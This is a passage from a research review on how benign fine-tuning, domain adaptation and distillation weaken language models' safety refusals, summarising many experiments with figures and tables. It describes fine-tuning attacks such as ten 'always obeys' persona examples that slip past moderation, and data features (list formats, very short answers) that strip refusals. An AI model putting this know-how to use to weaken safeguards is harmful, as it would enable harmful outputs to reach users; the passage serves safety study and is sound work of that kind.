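Both of those models are now obsolete, but newer models have the same problem. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* reports LoRA training on seven chat models from 2024 and 2025, with three runs of 1,600 examples each for every model and dataset. After training on Alpaca, the share of harmful requests that a model answered rose by at least ten percentage points in all 21 runs. The same happened in 18 of the 21 runs on Dolly and 15 of the 21 on Code-Alpaca, a set of programming instructions. The median rise was 22 points for Alpaca and Dolly and 15 points for Code-Alpaca.

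After training on Alpaca, Llama 3.1 8B answered between 34% and 59% of the harmful requests, up from 0.7%. The largest model, Qwen3 32B, changed less, going from 2.1% to at most 21.9% after training on any of the datasets. These figures count any substantive help with a harmful request, whereas the 2023 figures count only the worst score, so comparing them doesn't show that newer models are more fragile. Most of the damage came early in training. In the runs that ended with weakened refusals, the median rise was 9 percentage points after 25 of the 200 training steps and 18 points after 50.

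*Safety Offset Learning* found a much milder effect with nearly the same data. It tested Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B after LoRA training on 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. The models' average harm scores on AdvBench were between 1.00 and 1.13, where 1 is a clear refusal. The learning rate was half that of the other experiment, which could plausibly explain the difference, given the 2023 results. But the experiments also differed in the number of added weights, the version of the data and the test requests, so the learning rate may not be the main cause.

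### Which harmless examples do the damage

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, searched the Alpaca and Dolly datasets for the examples most similar to openly harmful ones. They measured similarity by the activations the examples produced in the model, or by the weight changes that training on them would cause, rather than by topic. Training Llama 2 7B Chat on the 100 Alpaca examples with the most similar activations gave an attack success rate of 71.0%, compared with 13.0% for 100 random examples and 65.8% for 100 openly harmful ones. Training on the 100 examples with the least similar weight changes gave a rate of 3.8%.

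The same 100 high-risk examples also did more damage than random examples to other models. Llama 3 8B had a rate of 57.0% after training on them, compared with 25.9% after training on random examples. For Gemma 7B, the rates were 49.3% and 34.2%. *DataShield* (2026) reports similar results for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. It ranks examples by how far they shift a model's activations towards compliance, and training on the 1,000 highest-ranked examples from Alpaca or Dolly severely damaged the models' safety.

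Many of the high-risk examples asked for a list or a calculation. He and colleagues therefore trained the model on 100 random list examples, which gave a rate of 39.4%, and on 100 random maths examples, which gave 56.3%. To separate the effect of format from that of subject, they also took 100 random examples and rewrote the answers as lists, keeping the questions and the substance of the answers the same. The rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%, so the format must have caused the increase. One likely reason is that a list begins with "1.", and training on such openings makes the model less likely to begin with an apology.

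Very short answers have a similar effect. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, searched Alpaca and Dolly for outliers, meaning examples with an unusually strong pull on the model's weights. More than 90% of the outliers they found first had very short answers. Training on answers of fewer than four tokens badly weakened Llama 2's refusals, presumably because the model is then trained only on opening tokens. It also made the model much less useful. For example, a model trained on one-token answers replied only "Cocaine" when asked to recommend an addictive medicine.

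Guan and colleagues then adjusted their search so that it stopped favouring short answers. Training on 100 outliers from Alpaca raised Llama 2's average harm score on HEx-PHI from 1.18 to 3.47. Training on the whole dataset raised it only to 1.38, and training on 100 random examples had no measurable effect. A small part of a dataset can evidently cause most of the loss of safety, and the rest can reduce that effect.

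How new the answers are to the model also matters. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes an experiment that kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with the model's own. With the same training procedure, the resulting models were much less harmful than those trained on the original answers. With Dolly, safety improved after the first pass through the data, then fell slightly below its starting level. This is good evidence that the content of the answers, rather than the fine-tuning process itself, causes most of the loss of safety. It also fits the result for very short answers, which are unlike a chat model's usual replies.

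Maths fits this pattern less clearly. He and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 100 random problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems, and the attack success rate averaged 41.0%. But *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* reports that Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 1,600 GSM8K problems, answered only 0.3% of the harmful requests, fewer than before the training. Newer models have probably had much more practice with worked maths, so the problems would be less new to them. This is a guess, and Springer and colleagues' finding that 100 maths problems badly damaged Qwen3 1.7B counts against it.

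Attackers could choose or write harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) warns that such examples can pass the filters that catch openly harmful data.

### Learning to answer what the model used to refuse

Harmless examples can also teach obedience directly. In 2023, Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples that gave the assistant a new identity as an agent that always obeys. None contained anything toxic, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them. After ten passes through these examples, the harmfulness rate was 87.3% for GPT-3.5 and 68.2% for Llama 2. Both models had scored 0% before training, even when the prompt gave them the same identity.

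The obedient persona has much less effect on newer models. In the tests for *Safety Offset Learning*, the average harm score on AdvBench after training on this persona was 1.26 for Llama 3.2 3B, 1.00 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.07 for Qwen3 4B. Better safety training or a difference in the test may explain this. The 2023 test prompts addressed the model by its obedient name, while the newer experiment seems to have used the ordinary benchmark requests.

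*Safety Offset Learning* mainly studies a less obvious kind of obedience training, in which a model learns to answer harmless questions that it used to refuse. It tested four sets of rewritten Alpaca instructions, keeping the answers, the number of examples and the amount of training the same. The average harm score after training ranged from 1.07 for the set the model had refused least often to 2.03 for the set it had refused most often, so the rewritten instructions must have caused the difference.

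In a second experiment, the lesson didn't always carry over to harmful requests. The experimenters added alarming words to harmless instructions for Llama 3.1 8B. When they scattered four such words through each instruction, the model initially refused 91% of them, and its attack success rate after training was 69%. When they put the same words together at the end, the model initially refused 94%, but its attack success rate after training was only 5%. With the words always in the same place, the model could apparently learn to ignore them there without losing its general tendency to refuse. Each result comes from a single training run, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance alone.

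This explanation probably accounts for only part of the damage from ordinary datasets. In a test on Llama 3.2 3B, the experimenters mixed rewritten examples with ordinary ones in training sets of 1,000. The attack success rate was 11% when a tenth of the examples were rewritten, 15% when half were, and 94% when all were. (These rates count every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. At 94%, the average harm score was 2.47 out of 5, so many answers were only mildly harmful.) A few borderline questions in a large dataset would therefore do little. Llama 3.1 8B also became somewhat more harmful after training on the high-risk Alpaca examples that He and colleagues picked out, although it had refused only 2% of them before training.

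One important check was inconclusive. If learning to answer weakens refusals, then training on the same rewritten questions with refusals as the answers shouldn't weaken them. The experimenters trained two models this way, and both were perfectly safe on AdvBench. But in a separate test, one refused every harmless request and the other refused two thirds of them. Models that refuse this indiscriminately would be safe on AdvBench whether or not the explanation is right.

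### Prompt templates

An application normally wraps each user's message in fixed text, called a prompt template, before passing it to the model. The template may include a safety prompt, which is an instruction to be helpful but avoid harm. Developers usually use the same template in training and deployment because a mismatch can lower performance.

*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that this habit increases the loss of safety. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B Chat on GSM8K with and without a safety prompt, then tested each version with and without the prompt. For the safety test, they wrote DirectHarm4, a set of 400 harmful requests in four categories where fine-tuned models often fail.

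| Template in training | Template in testing | Attack success rate | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Plain | 2.8% | 20.3% |
| No fine-tuning | Safety prompt | 0.0% | 6.5% |
| Plain | Plain | 11.0% | 33.4% |
| Safety prompt | Safety prompt | 18.1% | 33.5% |
| Safety prompt | Plain | 6.8% | 31.6% |
| Plain | Safety prompt | 1.1% | 30.0% |

Training with the safety prompt gave the worst result, since the model learned to solve maths problems whenever it saw the prompt, which then lost much of its protective effect. GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved the same way. With the safety prompt present in testing, its attack success rate was 0.75% before fine-tuning, 27.0% after fine-tuning with the prompt and 4.5% after fine-tuning without it. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the safety prompt out of training and adding it afterwards, which lowered Llama's maths accuracy by about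 three points.

The wording of the template affected safety even without a safety prompt. The 2023 experiment used Alpaca's own template in both training and testing. When Lyu and colleagues used that template in the same way while fine-tuning on maths problems, Llama's attack success rate rose from 4.8% to 46.4%, compared with 11.0% for the plain template. The template may therefore have caused part of the safety loss in the 2023 experiment.

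*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* compares newer models' activations at the end of the user's request with those at the last token of the template, just before the answer begins. In models with weakened refusals, harmful and harmless requests were as far apart at the end of the request as before fine-tuning. At the last template token, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size, compared with 87% in models that still refused. If fine-tuning mostly changes the activations at that point, this could explain why a different template would bring back some of the old behaviour. The measurements can't show whether the shrinkage causes the lost refusals or only accompanies them.

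### From cause to practice

These experiments show that harmless data can weaken refusals. Each compares a model with itself on the same test before and after training, so the training must have caused the change. The experiments with rewritten lists and self-written answers change only one feature of the data, so they also show the effect of that feature. It is much less clear whether a developer building a useful specialised model would see the same losses.

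Much of the training in these experiments had no practical purpose. Llama 2 could already follow instructions, and it got no better at this when Lyu and colleagues repeated the 2023 experiment with Alpaca. In Guan and colleagues' tests, training on 100 random Alpaca examples cut Llama 2's score on MT-Bench, a test of general ability, from 5.40 to 3.61, so a developer would have little reason to release the resulting model.

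In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier experimenters for choosing training settings arbitrarily. They tried several LoRA settings over five passes through the data and selected the versions most accurate on the new task, as a developer would. For 1,840 harmful requests, the table gives the share of answers that Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled harmful.

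| Model | Before | After school maths | After science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% |

None of these models lost much safety, and Qwen3 4B, which started out the least safe, improved a great deal. Harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two passes through the data, then fell as training continued. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why it fell. If the pattern is general, experiments that stop after a single pass may measure models when they are most harmful, while a developer who keeps training to improve accuracy would end up with a safer model. But they chose tasks with answers that are easy to mark, such as school maths, and the results may not apply to clinical notes or contracts.

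## Experiments that fine-tune small models for medicine, law and finance

Experiments that fine-tune models on medical, legal or financial material, as hospitals, law firms and banks do, have often found smaller losses of safety than experiments that use general collections such as Alpaca. But there are large exceptions, and two experiments with the same collection of medical exam questions gave opposite results.

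### An experiment with 216 training runs

Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, fine-tuned three small chat models (TinyLlama, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B) for each of three fields. The models have between 1.1 and 2.6 billion parameters. The experiment ran on one consumer graphics card and took about 16 weeks.

The medical data consisted of licensing-exam questions with four options and research questions with the answers yes, no or maybe. For law, the models had to pick the correct statement of a court's ruling or find clauses in contracts. The financial data combined written answers to financial instructions with news sentences to label by sentiment. Paramkusham also made an altered copy of each dataset, in which about 60% of the examples contained a misleading statement and usually another change, such as reordered answer options.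 Using four training methods and three random seeds brought the total to 216 runs.

The basic method was rank-16 LoRA, with the frozen weights compressed to four bits each to save memory. Each run made three passes through 9,502 medical examples or 15,000 legal or financial ones. To test safety, Paramkusham sent each model 200 harmful requests from HarmBench without any jailbreak. A program searched the first 600 characters of each answer for 24 stock refusal phrases, such as "I cannot", and counted the attack as successful if it found none. Paramkusham also used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. The score is the share of probability that a model gives to the true answers among those offered, so higher is better.

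The table shows the results of ordinary fine-tuning for the two models that had useful refusals beforehand. Each post-training figure is the average of three runs.

| Model | Field | Attack success before | After original data | After altered data | TruthfulQA before | After original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Medicine | 1.5% | 11.8% | 7.0% | 53.1% | 46.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Law | 1.5% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 53.1% | 52.3% |
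| Gemma 2 2B | Finance | 1.5% | 4.3% | 3.3% | 53.1% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Medicine | 8.5% | 13.3% | 12.0% | 43.4% | 40.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Law | 8.5% | 10.2% | 6.8% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Finance | 8.5% | 11.2% | 15.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |

The attack success rate rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but only by 3.3 percentage points on average, or about seven more of the 200 requests. The largest rise was for Gemma on the original medical data, from 3 requests to about 24. Many of the smaller changes are no bigger than the differences between seeds, and Paramkusham ran no significance tests. A small general loss of safety is likely because almost all the changes were in the same direction, but the six results for each model share one measurement of its starting rate, so they aren't independent.

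TinyLlama refused none of the 200 requests before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning could not lower its refusal rate. Its attack success rate afterwards was between 96.8% and 100%. TinyLlama was by far the least safe of the three models, but a comparison based only on the change after fine-tuning would rank it as the least harmed.

Changes in truthfulness did not consistently match changes in refusals. Gemma became less truthful after medical and financial training, while Llama became slightly more truthful after legal and financial training but also answered a few more harmful requests. A developer therefore can't infer one score from the other. Altering the training data had no consistent effect on either score, even though some altered examples contradicted the correct answer.

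### A false collapse

The first version of Paramkusham's paper reported a far more dramatic result, in which Llama 3.2 1B's attack success rate appeared to rise from 13.0% to 70.2% after training on the original legal data. The apparent rise occurred because the program searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, but the model often wrote its refusals with a curly one, and the program counted those refusals as successful attacks.

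Paramkusham corrected the program and rescored the saved answers. The rates for the three legal runs fell from 84.0% to 10.5%, from 49.0% to 12.0% and from 77.5% to 8.0%, and the starting rate fell to 8.5%. The revised paper still contains a copy of the old conclusion with the wrong figures.

The scoring error distorted the before-and-after comparison because the punctuation that the program missed was much more common in the fine-tuned model's replies. Scoring errors often matter less in such comparisons because they affect both measurements about equally. Even after the correction, the program only detects certain phrases. It counts a rambling, useless reply as a successful attack, and it would count an answer that begins "As an AI" as a refusal even if harmful instructions followed. TinyLlama's rate of 100% therefore shows only that it didn't refuse, and its answers may not have helped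 anyone do harm.

### Safety data that weakened refusals

The other three training methods were meant to preserve safety. All three used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of conversations in which people chose the better of two replies.

One method was direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training. Paramkusham applied it after ordinary fine-tuning, using 5,000 pairs of chosen and rejected replies, but it changed almost nothing because the model learned nothing from the pairs. The loss in the training logs stayed at about 0.693 (ln 2), which is its value when a model can't tell the two replies apart. The result therefore doesn't show whether preference training would help if the model did learn from it.

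Another method, safety replay, mixed the chosen replies into the field data. In the two models with safety training, the attack success rate was on average 9.6 points higher with this method than with ordinary fine-tuning. For Gemma on the original medical data, it was 44.7 points higher. Results also varied widely between runs, with three runs of Gemma on the same financial data giving rates of 2.0%, 15.0% and 69.5%. In ordinary fine-tuning, the loss on held-out field data varied very little between seeds, even where the safety results varied more, so a developer can't rely on that loss to reveal an unsafe run.

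Part of this increase may not come from the added replies. For law and finance, the replay runs used more than four times as much field data as the ordinary runs. For medicine, the field data was the same, so Gemma's 44.7-point increase is stronger evidence that the added replies had an effect. But the medical replay runs still made nearly three times as many updates, because they used smaller batches and included the added replies.

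For the last method, Paramkusham trained separate LoRA matrices on 10,000 chosen replies and added half of their effect to the weights of the field model. Leaving out fixed scaling factors, the combined change to a weight matrix is

$$\Delta W = B_d A_d + \tfrac{1}{2} B_s A_s$$

where $d$ marks the matrices trained on field data and $s$ those trained on the chosen replies. This raised the attack success rate by only 1.3 points on average, but it lowered Gemma's TruthfulQA score by a further 3.8 points. An earlier version of the code had added the matrices before multiplying them:

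$$\left(B_d + \tfrac{1}{2}B_s\right)\left(A_d + \tfrac{1}{2}A_s\right) = B_d A_d + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(B_d A_s + B_s A_d\right) + \tfrac{1}{4} B_s A_s$$

The middle terms combine matrices that were never trained together, and the intended safety change gets half the weight it should. The old code also left out part of the safety matrices. That code raised the attack success rate by 9.1 points, so the merging mistake did more damage than ordinary fine-tuning.

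Training on the chosen replies could itself weaken safety. When Paramkusham applied the matrices trained on them without any field training, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 24.5% for Gemma and from 8.5% to 10.5% for Llama, but fell from 100% to 88% for TinyLlama. Most of the chosen replies are helpful answers rather than refusals, so they probably gave Gemma practice in complying, while the few refusals probably taught TinyLlama, which had resisted none of the attacks, to refuse some. This would also explain why the results differ from those of Alssum and colleagues, who found that mixing in stored refusals was the most effective remedy.

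### Medical exam questions

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* gives the clearest evidence that data from a specialised field can be safer than general data. Besides the general datasets, it tested LoRA training on 1,600 questions from MedQA, the collection of licensing-exam questions that Paramkusham also used, with three runs for each of eight models. The share of harmful requests that the model answered fell in 16 of the 24 runs and never rose by more than 3.8 percentage points.

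Llama 3.1 8B answered between 1.0% and 1.4% of the harmful requests after training on MedQA, compared with at least 34% after training on Alpaca. The starting model, number of examples and training settings were the same, so the difference must come from the data.

*RefusalGuard* reports the opposite for the same model and the same collection. After ordinary LoRA training on MedQA, Llama 3.1 8B refused only 62% to 67% of harmful requests, hardly more than the 60.5% to 65.5% it refused after training on OpenOrca, a collection of general instructions. Both experiments used requests from AdvBench, so a difference in the test requests is unlikely to explain the large gap between their MedQA results. The experiments may have used different answer formats when turning the exam questions into training examples. An answer can be a single letter, the text of the correct option or a full explanation,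 and these formats could have very different effects on how a model begins its replies.

### Telecommunications and cybersecurity

Large losses of safety also occur outside medicine. In *SafeCOMM*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions and answers about telecommunications, many of which contained lists, tables or formulas. Training on the largest dataset raised Llama 2's share of unsafe answers from 5.0% to 36.7% on DirectHarm4 and from 2.0% to 20.1% on HEx-PHI. (One table swaps the two starting figures, but the rise is large either way.) The same training improved the model's accuracy on telecommunications questions from 29.0% to 38.7%, so a developer might well have kept the resulting model.

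Fine-tuning on 80 examples damaged safety about as much as fine-tuning on 8,000. Djuhera and colleagues held back a fifth of the examples for testing and trained in batches of 32, so five passes through the small dataset took about ten updates. This fits the earlier evidence from Llama 2, where most of the damage occurred in the first ten steps.

Cybersecurity models had the most severe losses of any field. In *CyberLLMInstruct*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) trained seven models with between 3.8 and 70 billion parameters on 54,928 instructions and answers. They tested the models for the ten main security risks in language model applications, as listed by the software security organisation OWASP. The test included 275 attacks, some of them encoded or spread over several messages, and scored each model on each risk from 0 (completely vulnerable) to 1 (fully secure).

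All seven models got worse on all ten risks. For prompt injection, in which an attacker writes input that makes the model misbehave, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 0.95 to 0.15. The smallest model, Phi 3 Mini, had the smallest drop on this risk, from 0.88 to 0.40. The largest, a version of Llama 2, fell from 0.85 to 0.20. This is weak evidence against the idea that small models are more fragile, although the models also differ in their original training.

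The training data in this experiment deliberately included malware code, phishing messages and other attack material, because defenders need to understand them. The experiment therefore does not show that harmless cybersecurity data weakens safety. The result still matters in practice, because a security company might want a model with exactly this training. To separate the effect of the subject from that of the malicious content, researchers would need to train the same models on only the harmless part of the data.

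### Why the losses differ

Apart from the safety test, the experiments used fairly similar methods, and the similarities rule out some simple explanations.

| Field | Model parameters | Examples in dataset | Passes | Learning rate | Safety test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, law and finance | 1.1–2.6 billion | 9,502–15,000 | 3 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Plain requests |
| Medical exams (24 runs) | 8–32 billion | 1,600 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Plain requests |
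| Telecommunications | 7–8 billion | 80–600,000 | 2–5 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | Plain requests |
| Cybersecurity | 3.8–70 billion | 54,928 | 10 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Includes disguised attacks |

Short training doesn't explain the small losses well. Paramkusham's models went through thousands of examples three times, whereas training on general data had weakened refusals after only 200 examples. The LoRA settings don't explain the small losses either, because Paramkusham used the same rank and learning rate as the experiment in which training on Alpaca did so much damage. Training on telecommunications data used half that learning rate, yet caused larger losses.

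The format of the data is a better explanation. In *Do as I do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B Chat on seven collections of multiple-choice questions, true-or-false questions, sentence completions and maths problems. When each collection was in its usual format, the trained model still followed 0% of a set of harmful instructions. By contrast, Alpaca and Dolly had weakened the same model's refusals in the 2023 experiment, though the test requests were different. When Eiras and colleagues changed the format of their seven collections, training on most of them made the model much more harmful.

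It is less clear why multiple-choice questions should be harmless. Their answers are short, and Guan and colleagues found that very short answers did serious damage in general data. Perhaps a model recognises exam questions and learns to answer briefly only for them. Something similar happened in *Safety Offset Learning*, where a model's refusals mostly survived if the alarming words in the training data were always in the same place. No experiment has tested this explanation on exam questions.

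Data format alone doesn't explain Paramkusham's own results. Fine-tuning on the original medical data raised Gemma's attack success rate by 10.3 points, while the original financial data raised it by only 2.8. Llama showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. The medical data consisted entirely of questions with fixed options, whereas the financial data included Finance-Alpaca, which incorporates part of the original Alpaca collection. If open-ended instructions were the main danger, the financial data should have done more harm.

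Some of the loss of safety may have gone undetected because Paramkusham trained the models with a template like Alpaca's but tested them with their own chat templates. Lyu and colleagues found that keeping the same template after training can weaken safety more than changing it, so a hospital that kept the training template in its application might see larger losses. A change of template can't explain the MedQA results, however, because those 24 runs used each model's chat template in both training and testing.

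The experiments with general data also mostly used plain requests, so plain requests can't explain why safety losses were smaller here. They may still have made the measured rates too low. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* tested a medical version of Llama 2 that answered none of 100 plain harmful requests. When the testers left out the chat template and varied how the model chose its tokens, the attack success rate was 18.4%. Without the same figure for the starting model, it is impossible to say how much of this came from the medical training.

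Paramkusham's models may also simply be hard to damage. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found only a small rise in harmful answers when they trained the same Llama 3.2 1B on school maths and science questions. Paramkusham didn't train any of the models on ordinary Alpaca for comparison, so the small losses in safety may reflect the models more than the data. A better test would use one small model, one set of medical records and the same template in training and testing, and compare training answers written as fixed options with answers written as free text.

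### Harms specific to a field

Most of these experiments tested general safety but not domain safety, and TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions don't fill that gap.

Djuhera and colleagues did test harms within their field, telecommunications. With other experts, they wrote 125 harmful requests about communication networks, covering topics such as radio equipment, user authentication and customer privacy. Llama 2 gave unsafe answers to 2.3% of them before fine-tuning and 28.0% afterwards, a rise close to that on the general tests. In this case, learning more about telecommunications did not make the model more careful with harmful requests in that field.

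Separate tests may be even more necessary in medicine. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,100 high-risk medical requests for *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* and found that some released medical models gave unsafe answers to most of them.

A bank may want a model to detect improper requests rather than answer customers. In *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to recognise breaches of Chinese financial regulations and reported that it could still recognise general harms. This doesn't show that the model would refuse harmful requests as a chatbot, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals without weakening its ability to recognise harm.

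## Experiments that distil a safe model into a smaller one

Researchers have tried distilling with harmless prompts and with harmful ones, and most of the students became less safe, including some that trained mainly on refusals. A teacher could in principle help a student keep refusing harmful requests, because its probabilities or answers may reflect some of its caution. But the loss is computed only on the training prompts, and a teacher rarely refuses harmless ones.

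### Soft targets on harmless instructions

Budathoki and colleagues used soft-target distillation to train three small chat models, each with a larger teacher from its own family. They distilled Llama 3.1 8B into Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 9B into Gemma 2 2B, and Qwen2.5 7B into Qwen2.5 3B. They trained each student for eight passes through 11,435 examples from Dolly. Half of the loss came from Dolly's human-written answers and half from the divergence between the teacher's and student's probabilities. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the students on the same answers without a teacher.

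They repeated the training with two prompt templates. The chat template is each model family's usual format, which uses special markers for the beginning and end of each turn. The plain template only labels the instruction and the response in ordinary words. The main safety tests used the chat template for every student, regardless of its training template, because most deployed chatbots use one. The table gives attack success rates.

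| Student | Test | Before | Fine-tuned, chat template | Distilled, chat template | Distilled, plain template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% | 27.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% | 14.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% | 17.8% |
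| Qwen2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% | 34.9% |

With the chat template, every distilled student became less safe on both tests, but so did every student trained without a teacher, often by a similar amount. The average rise was 15.5 percentage points with a teacher and 11.8 without, and most of that difference comes from Llama's result on HarmBench. Distillation clearly didn't preserve the students' safety, but apart from that one result, there is little sign that it did more damage than ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

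The teachers may not have been very safe themselves. Budathoki and colleagues label them as fine-tuned in one table, and the Llama and Gemma teachers followed instructions much better than the original chat models, which suggests that they had already been trained on Dolly. Separately, fine-tuning Gemma 2 9B on Dolly with the chat template raised its SORRY-Bench rate from 12.1% to 46.4%. If the Gemma teacher was a model like that, its student, at 51.4%, was about as unsafe as the teacher. A cleaner experiment would use the original chat models as teachers.

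### The effect of the template

Budathoki and colleagues argue that the student's template is the main cause of the loss. To test this, they gave the teacher and student different templates in some training runs.

| Student's template | Teacher's template | Llama, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | No distillation | 12.2% | 16.0% |
| Chat | Chat | 39.8% | 51.4% |
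| Plain | Plain | 29.8% | 19.2% |
| Chat | Plain | 13.4% | 18.3% |
| Plain | Chat | 11.4% | 16.9% |

These results don't support the argument. When only the student used the chat template, the rates rose by one or two points. Gemma's rate rose sharply only when both teacher and student used the chat template. Llama's rate rose sharply whenever the two templates matched, even if both were plain.

Gemma's results also suggest that a teacher can sometimes protect a student. With the chat template and no teacher, fine-tuning raised Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate to 53.2%. Adding a teacher that read the same examples in the plain template brought it down to 18.3%, although half of the loss still came from the same Dolly answers. Perhaps the teacher behaved more like its original self when it saw the plain template, and its probabilities limited how far the student changed. Or the conflicting signals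 may have stopped the student from learning much. Budathoki and colleagues don't report how well the students with mismatched templates followed instructions, so the results don't distinguish between these explanations.

Llama's rate of 29.8% with two plain templates is the main evidence that distillation weakens refusals even without the chat template, but it looks unreliable. The main experiment used the forward divergence. The rate was 12.6% with the reverse divergence and 12.5% with a combination of the two, close to the starting rate of 12.2%. Testing the original student without the start and end markers in the prompts also removed most of the effect, giving 17.5% compared with 16.4% for the starting model. The damage from the chat template was more consistent, with Llama's HarmBench rate still above 26% under the reverse and combined divergences.

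Budathoki and colleagues suggest protecting refusals by training the student with the plain template and deploying it with the chat template. Students trained this way refused much less often than before distillation when they were also tested with the plain template. On SORRY-Bench, the compliance rate rose from 19.9% to 41.0% for Gemma, from 35.2% to 50.6% for Llama and from 44.9% to 57.7% for Qwen. The training had weakened refusals mainly in the format it used, much as Lyu and colleagues found with safety prompts. A company that controls the template on its own server could benefit from this, but anyone who downloads the weights can choose a different template.

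Students trained with the plain template also learned less, at least when tested with the chat template. Gemma's instruction-following score, which measures overlap with reference answers, rose from 22.4 to only 23.6 after training with the plain template, compared with 30.2 after training with the chat template. Using the chat template for half of the training examples raised the score to 29.6, but the SORRY-Bench rate was still 38.9%.

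Measurements inside the students partly match their behaviour. After distillation with the chat template, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity to the original of 0.53 in Gemma, 0.54 in Qwen and 0.75 in Llama. After distillation with the plain template, the similarity was at least 0.97 in all three. The gap between harmful and harmless requests along this direction shrank by about half in Gemma and 30% in Qwen, but by 9% in Llama, which had the largest rise on HarmBench. Changes to this one direction therefore can't account for all of the lost refusals. All the measurements were taken with the chat template, so they would miss any damage that appears when the students are prompted with the plain one.

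### Training on a teacher's refusals

Zhang and colleagues gave the teacher harmful prompts instead, so that the training data would contain refusals. They sent 28,190 prompts in ten languages to o1-mini and trained each student on o1-mini's replies for two passes over the data, using rank-16 LoRA. This is response distillation, since OpenAI doesn't provide o1-mini's token probabilities. They tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts, some in languages absent from the training data, and GPT-4o labelled each reply as safe, unsafe or invalid (making no sense or not addressing the prompt).

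In the experiment, Gemma 2 2B's rate of unsafe replies rose from 5.0% to 21.6%, and Qwen3 8B's rose from 5.7% to 8.3%. Repeated training gave similar results, with averages over five runs of 19.7% for Gemma and 8.6% for Qwen. Llama 3 8B's rate started at 12.5% and ended between 11.7% and 13.9% in four runs. In three of those runs, however, its share of safe replies fell from 77% to between 71% and 72% because more of its replies were invalid.

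Some of the rise may come from better language skills. In Swahili and Javanese, which weren't in the training data, Qwen gave fewer invalid replies after distillation, and its unsafe replies rose by about the same amount. A model that can't understand a request will score as harmless on it, so learning to write coherently can make the model look less safe.

Zhang and colleagues propose three causes: forgetting, amplified flaws in the teacher, and the kind of refusal that o1-mini wrote. Forgetting certainly occurred, as accuracy on school maths problems fell by 4.6 to 7.8 percentage points in the three students. But Gemma and Llama lost almost the same amount of maths ability, so general forgetting can't explain why only Gemma lost much safety.

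The idea of amplified flaws is that a student copies its teacher's occasional mistakes and makes them more often. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) partly supports this, reporting that distillation passes on a teacher's errors disproportionately, and more so when the student relies more heavily on the teacher. But for o1-mini, the experiment can't distinguish amplification from ordinary copying, because some of the training replies may already have been harmful.

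### Boundary refusals

The remaining explanation concerns what Zhang and colleagues call boundary refusals, which are technically safe replies that discuss the sensitive subject at length. For example, when asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, o1-mini mentioned motorways and lower unemployment, then explained why they couldn't be separated from his crimes. The Gemma student listed ideas that had appealed to Germans, including nationalism and anti-communism. It had learned to discuss the subject without much of the teacher's careful argument.

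A simple refusal, by contrast, declines the request directly. Gemma 3 12B classified 57.2% of o1-mini's replies as simple refusals, 33.1% as boundary refusals and 9.7% as neither. The researchers then trained new students on the simple refusals alone.

| Student | Unsafe replies before | After training on all replies | After training on simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
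| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

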